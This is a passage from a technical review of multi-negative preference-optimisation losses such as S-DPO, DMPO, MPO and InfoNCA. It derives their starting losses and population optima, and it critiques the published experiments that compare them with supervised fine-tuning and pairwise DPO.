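At the start of training, every implicit reward is zero, so each of the $K$ terms in the sum in the S-DPO loss equals one. The loss is then $\ln(1+K)$ and the outer weight is $K/(K+1)$.

| K | Initial S-DPO loss | Initial outer weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 1.386 | 0.750 |
| 5 | 1.792 | 0.833 |
| 15 | 2.773 | 0.938 |

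The DMPO and all-pairs DPO losses start at $\ln 2 = 0.693$, with a gradient weight of one half, whatever the number of rejected samples, K. The MPO loss also starts at 0.693 when the chosen and rejected sets are the same size. The full-ranking loss starts at $\ln(n!)$ for n answers, which is 3.178 for four answers.

Chen and colleagues compare the validation losses of S-DPO and DPO on LastFM, a music-listening dataset. They report that the S-DPO loss "decreases faster and more significantly", and take this as evidence that several rejected samples provide larger and more meaningful gradients, thanks to hard-negative mining. The starting values alone make this hard to interpret, because with K = 3 the S-DPO loss has twice as far to fall to reach zero.

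A single hypothetical model shows the size of the effect. Suppose that training has put the preferred answer ahead of every rejected sample by the same gap in implicit reward. The two losses then give different numbers for exactly the same model:

| Gap | DPO loss | S-DPO loss, K = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.744 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.341 |

As the gap grows from 0 to 1, the DPO loss falls by 0.380 and the S-DPO loss by 0.643, even though the model's progress is identical. Dividing each loss by its starting value doesn't make the curves comparable, because the DPO loss then falls more, by 55% compared with 46% for S-DPO.

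At the first step, the gradient on the preferred answer is 1.5 times as large for K = 3 as in DPO. This increase comes entirely from the number of rejected samples, not from hard negatives, because all the shares are equal at that point. A higher learning rate would have a similar effect in DPO, and optimisers such as Adam remove much of a constant factor because they rescale each update by the recent size of the gradients.

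Chen and colleagues also track the implicit reward of the preferred answer, which has the same scale for any K when β is fixed. They find that it rises more, and more steadily, with S-DPO than with DPO. This is better evidence of a difference in training than the loss curves, but it doesn't show how much of the rise comes from the larger outer weight. To compare losses across values of K, a developer can compute the same measure for every model, such as the pairwise DPO loss on a fixed set of validation pairs.

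## What the losses converge to, and when that is supervised fine-tuning

Losses that start at different values for different K can still produce the same trained model. One way to check is to compare their population optima. A loss's population optimum is the model that minimises it when the data are unlimited and the model can give each answer any probability. For S-DPO, this optimum has a simple formula, which shows when training on comparisons between a preferred answer and several rejected ones gives a different model from SFT.

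### Telling preferred answers from noise

Noise-contrastive estimation (NCE) learns a distribution by training a classifier to tell real samples from samples of a known noise distribution. *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (Ma and Collins, 2018) analyses a ranking version, in which the classifier must pick one real sample out from K noise samples. S-DPO uses the same task, with the preferred answer as the real sample and the rejected ones as noise.

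Let $p(y\mid x)$ be the distribution of preferred answers to a prompt, and $q(y\mid x)$ the distribution of rejected ones. For a film recommender, $p$ is the chance that a user with this history watches each film next, and $q$ is uniform if developers pick the wrong titles at random. Draw one answer from $p$ and K from $q$, all independently, and shuffle them. By Bayes' rule, the probability that answer $i$ is the one from $p$ is

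$$P(i\mid y_0,\dots,y_K)=\frac{p(y_i)\prod_{j\neq i}q(y_j)}{\sum_{k}p(y_k)\prod_{j\neq k}q(y_j)}=\frac{p(y_i)/q(y_i)}{\sum_{k}p(y_k)/q(y_k)}$$

The second form comes from dividing the top and bottom by the product of all the $q(y_j)$.

S-DPO's classifier gives answer $i$ the probability $e^{\hat r_i}/\sum_k e^{\hat r_k}$. Its average cross-entropy loss is smallest when these probabilities equal the true ones for every possible set of answers. So $e^{\hat r}$ must be proportional to $p/q$, with a factor that can vary between prompts but not between answers to the same prompt. Since $\hat r=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, solving for $\pi$ gives

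$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

K does not appear in the formula. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) makes the same point about InfoNCE, a loss of this form used there to train networks on speech, images and text. The best score is proportional to a ratio of two densities, however many negatives there are. For K = 1, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proves the formula for DPO without assuming the Bradley-Terry model. All-pairs DPO has the same optimum, because its average over K independent pairs has the same expected value as the loss on one pair.

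### What the derivation assumes

The draws must be independent. This condition fits well for a recommender whose developers pick the rejected films at random. They normally exclude the film the user chose, but this doesn't affect the optimum when the draws are uniform, because every set of K other films is equally likely whichever film the user chose.

The preferred and rejected answers are not independent when a judge compares two answers and the winner becomes the preferred one. Suppose people choose answer A over answer B 80% of the time. The DPO loss is smallest when $\sigma(\hat r_A-\hat r_B)=0.8$, so at β = 1 the odds of A against B become 4 times what they were under the reference model. The formula above, with $p=(0.8,0.2)$ and $q=(0.2,0.8)$, instead gives a factor of 16. For judged pairs, the correct optimum is therefore $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, normalised, from the Bradley-Terry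 derivation.

The two distributions must also overlap. Ma and Collins assume a finite set of possible answers and a noise distribution that gives each of them a nonzero probability. A language model sampled at temperature 1 meets the second condition in principle, because its softmax gives every token a nonzero probability. But a chat dataset with a few answers per prompt covers almost none of the possible replies. The loss contains no direct information about the rest, so their probabilities depend on how the network generalises.

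### The limit in which the loss becomes SFT

With unlimited data, SFT converges to $p$, the distribution of the preferred answers. S-DPO converges to the same $p$ if β = 1 and the rejected samples come from the reference model, because their distribution $q$ then cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the formula. Pan and colleagues note this for DPO. Errors in the reference model cancel too, so S-DPO converges to $p$ whether the initial round of SFT went well or badly.

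The gradients also converge. When β = 1, $e^{\hat r_i}$ is just $\pi_\theta(y_i)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)$. Its average over samples from the reference model tends to

$$\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=1$$

The sum over the K rejected samples therefore grows like K, and the outer weight $w$ in the S-DPO gradient tends to one. The combined push on the rejected samples, $\sum_i s_i\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i)$, tends to

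$$\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)=0$$

because the probabilities always add up to one. Only $-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w)$ is left, which is the SFT gradient.

At the first training step, the expected gradient is $\beta K/(K+1)$ times the SFT gradient for any K and any β, because the model still equals the reference and the gradient terms from the rejected samples average to zero. DPO with β = 0.1 and rejected samples from the SFT model therefore starts as SFT with a gradient one-twentieth the size, plus noise from the rejected samples.

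In the ideal case, any difference from SFT must come from $q$ or β, and small details of the sampling can change $q$. Lowering the sampling temperature concentrates $q$ on the answers that the reference model favours, and the optimum then gives those answers less probability than $p$ does. Discarding rejected samples that match the preferred answer also matters when answers are short. With one rejected sample per prompt, it replaces $q$ in the formula with $q(1-q)$. If $p$, $q$ and the reference model all equal (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and β = 1, the optimum becomes (0.596, 0.255, 0.149) instead of $p$, because the most common answer is often preferred but can be rejected only when another answer is preferred. The effect is negligible for long chat answers, which almost never match exactly.

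Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, connect SFT with DPO without using rejected samples. They start from imitation learning, where a model must match an expert's behaviour while staying close to a base model. They rewrite this as a search for a reward function and substitute DPO's implicit reward. If they measure the mismatch with the expert by total variation, the result is the SFT loss. The step that produces this equivalence is valid only for rewards between −½ and ½, and log-ratios for long answers easily exceed that range. The equivalence also does not imply that SFT and DPO end at the same model.

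The reference model drops out of the SFT gradient, so nothing in the loss keeps the trained model close to the base model. Wang and colleagues suggest a lower learning rate during SFT to compensate. In their chat experiments with 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, this raised the win rate by up to six points, from 15.6% to 21.5%.

### What the rejected samples and β change

Suppose users with a certain history choose their next film from three options with probabilities $p=(0.5,0.3,0.2)$, and SFT has learned this distribution exactly. A developer then applies S-DPO, drawing rejected titles uniformly. Since $\pi_{\text{ref}}=p$ and $q$ is constant, the optimum is proportional to $p^{1+1/\beta}$.

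| Model | Waterloo Bridge | The Wizard of Oz | Braveheart | Hit rate if titles are sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.380 |
| S-DPO, β = 5 | 0.533 | 0.289 | 0.178 | 0.389 |
| S-DPO, β = 1 | 0.658 | 0.237 | 0.105 | 0.421 |
| S-DPO, β = 0.5 | 0.781 | 0.169 | 0.050 | 0.451 |

S-DPO sharpens the distribution here, and more so at a lower β. Sampling whole titles from the SFT model at a lower temperature would have the same effect without further training. The order of the titles doesn't change, so every model in the table would be right half the time if it always recommended its most probable title. In this ideal case, S-DPO can improve HR@1 only if the recommender samples its titles. If it always recommends the most probable one, any gain over SFT must come from a departure from the ideal case, most obviously that the SFT model has not learned $p$.

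For example, an imperfect SFT model might give the three titles probabilities of (0.35, 0.40, 0.25), wrongly ranking The Wizard of Oz first. The optimum now depends on where the rejected titles come from:

| β | Rejected titles drawn uniformly | Rejected titles drawn from the SFT model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | (0.381, 0.393, 0.226) | (0.379, 0.380, 0.241) |
| 1 | (0.507, 0.348, 0.145) | (0.500, 0.300, 0.200) |
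| 0.5 | (0.655, 0.270, 0.075) | (0.650, 0.205, 0.146) |

At β = 5, the model stays so close to the reference that it still ranks the wrong title first, even with unlimited data. At β = 1 or below, training with either source of rejected titles corrects the ranking, but the model recovers $p$ only when β = 1 and the rejected titles are sampled from the SFT model. More SFT would also recover $p$, given enough data. If the SFT model already matched $p$, using its samples as the rejected titles would leave nothing to learn at any β, because $p/q$ would equal one for every answer.

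A smaller β takes the model further beyond $p$. At β = 0.1, with rejected titles from the imperfect SFT model, the optimum is (0.996, 0.002, 0.002). The result is very different if the developer keeps drawing new rejected samples from the model as it trains. Pan and colleagues study a simplified version of this online setting, with fixed preferred answers, and conclude that it essentially reduces to SFT on those answers. Setting $q=\pi$ in the formula shows why, since the solution is then proportional to $p^{1/(1+\beta)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\beta/(1+\beta)}$, which is close to $p$ when β is small. For the same three titles and β = 0.1, it is (0.486, 0.309, 0.205). As the model approaches $p$, the new rejected samples increasingly resemble the preferred ones, so the loss stops pushing the model further.

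A developer can also solve the formula for the distribution of rejected samples that would make $p$ the optimum at some other β. This distribution is proportional to $p^{1-\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\beta}$. At β = 0.1 it is almost $p$, so the rejected samples would have to be nearly as good as the preferred ones. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) also derives an ideal distribution for rejected answers. Its derivation uses a Bayesian account in which preference optimisation learns the normalised ratio between the target model's probabilities and the reference model's.

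### What K changes

More rejected samples make training less noisy but don't change the optimum. Ma and Collins prove that, for any fixed K of at least one, the ranking version of NCE converges to the true distribution as the number of training examples grows. This holds even when the normalising constant differs between prompts, as in DPO. A second version, which classifies each sample separately as real or noise, requires the constant to be the same for every prompt. They also show that, for large K, the ranking version's error differs from that of maximum likelihood (SFT, for a language model) by at most a constant divided by $\sqrt K$.

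When the rejected samples have the same distribution as the preferred ones and β = 1, the variance of the parameters estimated with $K$ rejected samples is $(K+1)/K$ times the variance under SFT. One rejected sample doubles the variance, three increase it by a third and fifteen by about 7%. DPO uses one rejected sample, so it would need twice as many preferred answers as SFT to estimate the same distribution equally well. In the limit where the two methods share a target, SFT is more precise and takes less computation, so a developer has no reason to add rejected samples there.

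Lowering β amplifies the noise, because the optimum raises $p/q$ to the power 1/β. If $p/q$ for one answer is 10% too high in the training data, that answer's probability relative to the others is too high by 10% at β = 1, but by a factor of 2.6 at β = 0.1.

The experiments of Ma and Collins are consistent with this. In simulations with 100 possible labels, NCE approached maximum likelihood as K rose, and a very small K was enough when the training sample was large. They also trained small next-word predictors on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. Their smallest network reached 113.8 with K = 200 and 110.6 with K = 1,600, compared with 111.5 for maximum likelihood. S-DPO typically uses far fewer rejected samples, between 3 and 15, but Ma and Collins drew their noise from overall word frequencies,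 which ignore the context. Noise closer to the real data should need fewer samples.

### InfoNCA and scored answers

Some datasets have a numerical score for every answer. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, use the scores directly in a loss called InfoNCA. They suppose that one of the answers to a prompt came from an ideal model proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\alpha}$, where $r$ is the score and α a second temperature, and that the others came from the reference model. The ratio of the two distributions is proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, so the chance that answer $i$ is the ideal one is a softmax of the scores. InfoNCA trains the classifier to match these probabilities:

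$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCA}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\sum_i\frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}}\,\log\frac{e^{\hat r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\hat r_j}}$$

As α approaches zero, the whole target moves to the answer with the highest score. The loss then becomes S-DPO, or DPO if there are only two answers.

At the optimum, $\hat r$ equals $r/\alpha$ plus a constant, so the trained model is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/(\alpha\beta)}$. The theorem in the paper has $e^{r/\alpha}$ instead, because it defines the model without the β in the training loss, and the two agree only at β = 1. By default, Chen, He and colleagues set both α and β to 0.01 and train for one epoch on answers scored out of 10. A one-point advantage in score would then multiply an answer's odds by $e^{10{,}000}$ at the true optimum, or by $e^{100}$ according to the theorem. Either way, the model would give only the highest-scoring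 answer. One epoch of training can't get close to that, so in such settings the formula indicates the direction of training but is little help in predicting the final model.

The paper also argues that applying DPO to many pairs lacks InfoNCA's guarantee of reaching the optimal model. This criticism is too harsh when the answers are drawn independently, since all-pairs DPO then has the same optimum as S-DPO. It is fairer when pairs are built by always choosing the best-scoring answer, although InfoNCA with α near zero has the same problem.

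### When the optimum moves or disappears

DMPO reduces to DPO at K = 1. For larger K, it compares the preferred answer's reward with the average reward of the rejected samples instead of modelling a choice of one answer out of K + 1, so its optimum depends on K. As K grows, that average approaches the mean reward under $q$, and minimising the loss makes $e^{\hat r}$ proportional to $p/q-c$, where $c$ is a positive constant smaller than the lowest $p/q$. Subtracting $c$ widens the relative gaps between answers, especially for the least likely ones. In the first film example, with β = 1 and uniform $q$, $c$ is about 0.435. DMPO's optimum moves from (0.658, 0.237, 0.105) at K = 1 to (0.755, 0.198, 0.047) for very large K, while S-DPO's does not change. Varying K in a DMPO experiment therefore changes the target as well as the noise.

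When $p$ and $q$ overlap, even a perfect classifier sometimes picks the wrong answer, so the S-DPO loss cannot reach zero. Van den Oord and colleagues derive a lower bound on InfoNCE, and the same reasoning shows that the S-DPO loss is at least $\ln(K+1)-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$. For the three films with uniform $q$, the divergence is 0.069, so with K = 3 the loss starts at 1.386 and cannot fall below 1.317. A training loss close to zero means either that preferred and rejected answers barely overlap, or that the model has memorised which answers are preferred.

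If no answer to a prompt belongs to both the preferred and the rejected set, the loss has no minimum that a model can reach. Gupta and colleagues prove this for MPO. The gradient with respect to a rejected answer's implicit reward is that answer's share of the total weight. This share is positive as long as the answer has any probability, so making the answer less likely always lowers the loss, which approaches its lowest value only as the probability of every rejected answer goes to zero. The same holds for DPO and S-DPO on a prompt with fixed answers. The gradient does shrink quickly. With K = 3 and the preferred answer ahead of every rejected one by 5 in implicit reward, the outer weight is only 0.02. The preferred answer need not become more likely, because the loss also falls if that answer loses probability more slowly than the rejected ones.

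InfoNCA avoids this because its target gives every answer a positive share, and the loss reaches its minimum when the classifier matches those shares. This minimum fits the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to the scores, as maximising reward with a KL penalty requires. Gupta and colleagues call this stationary point suboptimal because it does not fit $\pi$ itself to the scores, but that is a fault only if the developer wants the model to ignore the reference.

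Most real datasets contain each prompt only once, with fixed answers, so any single prompt looks like the case without overlap. Training can still come closer to the population optimum because prompts share the same network. A film rejected for one user is often the preferred answer for another with a similar history, and if the network treats the two users alike, the opposing updates balance near the ratio $p/q$. Chat answers hardly ever recur across prompts, so this balance is much weaker for chat, and the final model depends more on the learning rate and on when the developer stops training.

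## Testing the gain over supervised fine-tuning and over pairs

The population optima assume unlimited data, so only experiments can show whether extra rejected samples produce a better model on real datasets. Four studies compare losses that use several rejected samples with SFT, DPO or both, in recommendation, chat and mathematics. Most of their results favour several answers over a single pair, but the margins are small and the designs often don't rule out other explanations.

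### What a fair test needs

Preference training adds rejected samples, but it also adds training steps and often new preferred answers. To isolate the effect of the rejected samples, an experimenter needs an SFT baseline that trains further on the same preferred answers. One such baseline is rejection fine-tuning (RFT), which is SFT on only the preferred answers from a preference dataset. If RFT does as well as the preference loss, the rejected samples did not improve the result.

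Both methods in a comparison should also get the same amount of training. For each prompt, SFT processes one answer, DPO processes two, and S-DPO with K = 3 processes four. DPO and S-DPO also need the reference model's probabilities. Matching the number of steps therefore favours the losses that process more answers per step, and matching training time is a stricter condition.

The pairwise baseline needs its own tuning because DPO's result depends on β, the learning rate and the choice of rejected answer. Settings that suit S-DPO may leave DPO undertrained, since S-DPO makes larger updates at the start of training. Another useful control is to train DPO on the same K rejected samples as separate pairs. This shows whether a gain comes from the extra rejected samples or from the softmax that combines them.

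The decoding method can also create an apparent gain, because sampled answers score higher when the model's distribution is sharper, as in the film examples of the previous section. A fair test uses greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most probable next token, or tunes the sampling temperature separately for each model.

A small test set can hide a real gain of a few points or produce a false one. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ independent test cases right, the standard error of its score is

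$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Near $p=0.5$, the standard error is 5 percentage points for 100 cases and 1.6 for 1,000. If two models are tested on separate sets of questions, each set needs about 2,200 questions for a three-point gain to equal two standard errors of the difference. Testing both models on the same questions is more sensitive, because the analyst can look only at the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. This requires both models' results for each question, not just their totals.

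Scores also vary between training runs, for instance because the order of the examples changes. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, measured this variation with a pipeline in which only the loss function changed. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with the original DPO and five times with each of 19 variants, then tested the models on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school-level word problems. The original DPO averaged 49.8%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs, and the best variant averaged 53.9%. That difference would be significant in a single comparison (p = 0.013). But with 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 62% if the comparisons were independent. Li therefore used a threshold of 0.0026, and no variant was significantly better than DPO.

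Five runs per method are too few to rule out gains of a few points, and none of Li's variants compares one preferred answer with several rejected ones. But the experiment does show that a two-point gain from a single training run could easily be chance. Repeated runs can mislead too, since a fault in how a standard PyTorch component handled random seeds at first made Li's supposedly different runs identical.

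Li's comparison of SFT with DPO shows why both methods should train on the same preferred answers. SFT beat DPO by 54.4% to 49.1% at 1.5 billion parameters, but lost by 76.4% to 83.9% at 7 billion. The SFT models learned from the dataset's own solutions, while the DPO pairs came from the model's attempts at the same problems. The larger model already scored 75.8% before training, so it may have had little left to learn from the dataset's solutions. The larger SFT model also lost 3.9 points because some correct answers were not in the format the scoring program required.

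### How the four studies were set up

Chen and colleagues tested S-DPO on recommendation with Llama2-7B. They trained the model with SFT for up to five epochs (passes through the data), kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, and then ran three epochs of preference training with β = 1. The data were 943 user histories from MovieLens, 1,220 from LastFM and 6,031 from Goodreads, a website for rating books. They used 80% of each dataset for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. Each test list held the correct item and 20 random ones.

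Gupta and colleagues tested MPO on chat. They first trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B with SFT on UltraChat, a collection of conversations. They then trained the models for one epoch with a preference loss on the four scored answers to each UltraFeedback instruction. MPO treats the answers that score above the prompt's mean as preferred. One of their baselines prefers only the top-scoring answer and rejects the other three, which makes it S-DPO with K = 3. The main test was AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 questions. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers.

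Leng and colleagues compared RFT and DPO with four losses for groups of answers. In their offline experiments, the answers came from 16 models and were fixed before training. They trained SFT models with 4, 7 and 32 billion parameters for one epoch (1,139 steps). For the two smaller models, they tried four values of β from 2 to 15. They dropped prompts whose preferred and rejected answers had overlapping reward scores.

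Their online experiment started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a model without instruction tuning, and ran for 100 steps with β fixed at 5. The model wrote eight answers to each mathematics problem, and the number of correct answers varied. RFT trained on the correct answers, DPO on one random pair, and the group losses on all eight answers. Each run generated its own training data, so the methods used the same problems and marking rule, but not the same answers.

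Feng, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *Sequence-level Large Language Model Training with Contrastive Preference Optimization*, used a loss with the same form as S-DPO. They first trained two older open models, GPT2-XL and OpenLlama-3B, with 2,000 steps of SFT on half of Dolly, a dataset of 15,011 instructions with reference answers. They then trained with the contrastive loss for 200 or 1,000 steps, using β = 5 and 11 rejected samples per prompt. For the baseline, they continued SFT for the same number of steps.

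Feng and colleagues obtained these rejected samples without labelling. They either sampled them from the language model or made them from the reference answers, by taking answers to other prompts, resampling 15% of the tokens or cutting an answer short. In some runs they also ranked the candidates by how similar their embeddings (numerical representations of the text) were to the reference answer's, and used the full-ranking loss. They then used GPT-3.5 to compare 1,000 of each model's outputs with the reference answers.

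### The gain over further SFT

The online experiment by Leng and colleagues has the best-matched SFT baseline. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The NLL term is the SFT loss on preferred answers, added here with a weight of 1. The margin loss is DMPO extended to several preferred answers.

| Loss | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH500 | Minerva | Olympiad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
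| RFT | 16.2 | 12.9 | 61.7 | 82.0 | 39.0 | 46.7 | 43.1 |
| DPO without NLL | 17.5 | 14.2 | 59.4 | 83.0 | 38.6 | 48.1 | 43.5 |
| DPO with NLL | 18.1 | 18.1 | 61.1 | 85.4 | 42.3 | 49.0 | 45.7 |
| All-pairs with NLL | 19.4 | 19.8 | 66.7 | 83.4 | 38.2 | 51.9 | 46.6 |
| Margin with NLL | 22.5 | 19.4 | 68.0 | 84.4 | 43.8 | 47.9 | 47.6 |
| MPO with NLL | 21.7 | 18.3 | 65.3 | 84.6 | 44.1 | 51.9 | 47.6 |
| Averaged S-DPO with NLL | 18.8 | 17.7 | 67.0 | 86.2 | 43.4 | 50.8 | 47.3 |

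With the NLL term, the group losses beat RFT by 3.5 to 4.5 points on average. Each is the RFT loss plus a comparison with wrong answers, so this gap is a fairly direct estimate of what the wrong answers add. Averaged over the four losses, the gain is positive on all six benchmarks, ranging from 2.7 points on MATH500 to 5.9 on AIME25. DPO without the NLL term is only 0.4 points ahead of RFT, so comparison with a single wrong answer helped little here unless the model also kept training directly on right answers.

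The scores are probably somewhat too high for every method, because Leng and colleagues tested each run every five steps on these same benchmarks and reported its best checkpoint. Choosing the best of about 20 noisy scores inflates the result, especially for the methods whose scores fluctuate most. They also don't report how much scores vary between training runs. Even so, four related losses all beat RFT by several points, which would be unlikely if training on wrong answers didn't help. The group losses also beat RFT on all three models in their offline experiments.

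The results from Feng and colleagues point the same way, though the gain depends on more than the number of rejected samples. The table shows how often GPT-3.5 preferred the output of OpenLlama-3B to the reference answer:

| Training after the first 2,000 SFT steps | Extra steps | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| More SFT | 200 | 50.5 |
| Samples from the model as rejected answers | 200 | 56.0 |
| The same, with ranking | 200 | 64.3 |
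| More SFT | 1,000 | 52.2 |
| Altered or mismatched reference answers as rejected answers | 1,000 | 57.6 |
| The same, with ranking | 1,000 | 60.8 |

Without the ranking, the contrastive loss gained about 5.5 points over SFT at both training lengths. The standard error of each difference is about 2.2 points if we ignore that the models answered the same questions, so either gain would be fairly unlikely to arise by chance. The largest reported gain, 13.8 points, includes the ranking, which adds information from an embedding model. On GPT2-XL, the smaller of the two models, the ranked loss gained only 3.5 points when the rejected answers came from the model itself, and 0.5 points when they were altered or mismatched reference answers.

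Feng and colleagues matched the number of steps but not the computation. They argue that the contrastive loss adds very little overhead because it only makes the batch larger. But processing twelve answers per prompt instead of one can take up to about twelve times as much computation. The SFT baseline had also trained on the same answers many times, since 2,000 steps with a batch of 64 prompts amount to about 17 passes through the training half of Dolly, and the next 1,000 steps add more than eight. Its win rate still rose from 50.5% after 200 extra steps to 52.2% after 1,000, but the baseline may have had little left to learn from that data.

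The population optimum doesn't explain the gain over supervised fine-tuning (SFT). At β = 5, with rejected samples from the reference model, the optimum of the contrastive loss is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{4/5}\,p^{1/5}$, where $p$ is the distribution of preferred answers and the optimum of SFT. The contrastive optimum is therefore much closer to the existing SFT model than the optimum of further SFT is. The gain more probably comes from how the two losses behave on a small dataset, or from how the rejected samples were made. When the model generated them, it sampled each token from the 50 most probable ones, which shifts the distribution of rejected answers and therefore the optimum.

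Contrastive training had a lower win rate than SFT on a second task, in which OpenLlama-3B had to continue a Wikipedia passage from its first 15%. The model trained with the ranking loss and four continuations of other passages as rejected samples had a win rate of 45.5%, compared with 50.8% for SFT. Averaging the parameters of the two models, with 90% of the weight on the SFT model, raised the win rate to 53.8%. Feng and colleagues suggest that the rejected samples were too noisy for this task. However, the purely contrastive model scored higher than SFT on MAUVE (0.610 compared with 0.524), which measures how closely a whole collection of generated text resembles human text.

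The recommendation experiments don't separate the effect of rejected samples from the effect of extra training. Chen and colleagues trained S-DPO and DPO for three more epochs than the SFT baseline. The preferred titles were the same in both stages, so the SFT model had already seen all the right answers. Choosing its checkpoint by validation loss also gives some protection against undertraining. But HR@1 can keep rising after that loss reaches its minimum, because the loss penalises overconfident mistakes while HR@1 only counts correct titles. For Llama2-7B, Chen and colleagues show the SFT scores only in a bar chart, where DPO is better than SFT overall and S-DPO is better than both.

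Chen and colleagues also report that S-DPO improved HR@1 on LastFM by 47% over LLaRA, the SFT-trained recommender of Liao and colleagues. The two scores seem to come from different test sets. LLaRA's figures fit 55 correct and 121 valid answers for the 122 users that the LastFM split should leave for testing. S-DPO's valid ratio of 0.9992 doesn't fit 122 outputs, because one invalid answer would lower the ratio to 0.9918. The LastFM valid ratios for DPO and S-DPO fit about 2,500 outputs, perhaps several for each user.

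In chat, the gap between SFT and preference training is much larger. On Mistral-7B, the length-controlled win rate was 8.4% for SFT, 16.6% for DPO and 18.4% for MPO. On Llama-3-8B, the three scores were 6.2%, 16.9% and 18.4%. Gupta and colleagues took the SFT scores from an earlier paper. Those SFT models were trained only on UltraChat, not on the preferred answers in UltraFeedback, so the gap reflects the value of a whole second stage with new data. An RFT baseline trained on the top-scoring UltraFeedback answers would show how much of the gain depends on the rejected ones.

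### The gain over pairs

Chen and colleagues included the control that gives DPO the same three rejected samples as separate pairs. These are the HR@1 scores on the three recommendation datasets:

| Loss | LastFM | MovieLens | Goodreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one rejected sample | 0.6342 | 0.4947 | 0.6381 |
| DPO, three rejected samples as pairs | 0.6413 | 0.4947 | 0.6628 |
| S-DPO, K = 3 | 0.6477 | 0.5263 | 0.6661 |

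S-DPO came first on all three datasets, but the differences are small for tests of this size. On MovieLens, which had about 95 test users, S-DPO gave 50 correct answers and each version of DPO gave 47. The standard error of each score is about 5.1 percentage points, larger than the gap of 3.2 points. Even in the most favourable case, where S-DPO was correct for every user that DPO was and for three more, an exact test on those three users would give p = 0.25.

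Part of S-DPO's gain on MovieLens also comes from naming listed films more reliably. S-DPO produced one invalid output, compared with three for single-pair DPO and five for three-pair DPO. Among valid outputs, S-DPO was right 53.2% of the time, compared with 51.1% for single-pair DPO and 52.2% for three-pair DPO. Restricting outputs to listed titles might remove much of the difference.

Goodreads has about 600 test users, so the standard error of each score is about 1.9 points. Adding two more pairs raised DPO's score by 2.5 points, or about 15 users, and replacing the pairs with S-DPO added another 0.3 points, or about two users. Most of the gain on this dataset therefore came with the extra rejected samples, and very little with the softmax. Three-pair DPO also makes three times as many comparisons per epoch as ordinary DPO, so longer training may account for some of its improvement.

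On LastFM, S-DPO scored 1.4 points higher than single-pair DPO and 0.6 points higher than three-pair DPO. If the test had 2,500 independent outputs, each score would have a standard error of about one point. The standard error would be larger if many outputs came from the same users.

Chen and colleagues report a score of 0.6661 for S-DPO on Goodreads in this comparison but 0.6609 in their main results, where they had searched over K = 3 and K = 5. They may have chosen K on validation data, or the two figures may come from different runs. The gap between the figures suggests how much S-DPO's score can vary, and it is larger than S-DPO's lead over three-pair DPO. All the losses used the same learning rate and β = 1, which may not have been the best settings for DPO.

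*DynamicPO* is only a partly independent check on these results. It reuses LastFM and Goodreads with the same split and the same kind of 21-item test, and its scores for four older recommenders match those of Chen and colleagues to four decimal places. However, it adds a third dataset, of video games from the Steam store.

For chat, Gupta and colleagues compared several ways of using the four answers to each prompt. Arena-Hard is a second test, with 500 technical questions, and all the scores are win rates in per cent:

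| Loss | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair | 16.6 | 12.7 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| DPO on all six pairs | 14.9 | 8.8 | 16.3 | 13.7 |
| InfoNCA | 14.8 | 9.7 | 15.9 | 14.8 |
| One preferred, three rejected | 15.2 | 10.1 | 17.3 | 15.9 |
| MPO | 18.4 | 13.2 | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| W-MPO | 20.3 | 12.8 | 20.1 | 18.5 |

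Adding rejected samples did not by itself reliably improve on training with a single pair. The loss with one preferred and three rejected answers scored 1.4 points below single-pair DPO on AlpacaEval 2 with Mistral-7B and 0.4 points above it with Llama-3-8B. On Arena-Hard, it scored 2.6 points below it with both models. InfoNCA and DPO on all six pairs, which also used all four answers, scored below single-pair DPO in every column.

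This may be because, when only the top-scoring answer is preferred, the loss pushes down the second-best answer, which the judge may have scored almost as highly. MPO puts that answer in the preferred set if it scores above the mean. Random wrong titles in a recommendation dataset are much less likely to be almost as good as the preferred title, so the extra rejected samples may do less harm there.

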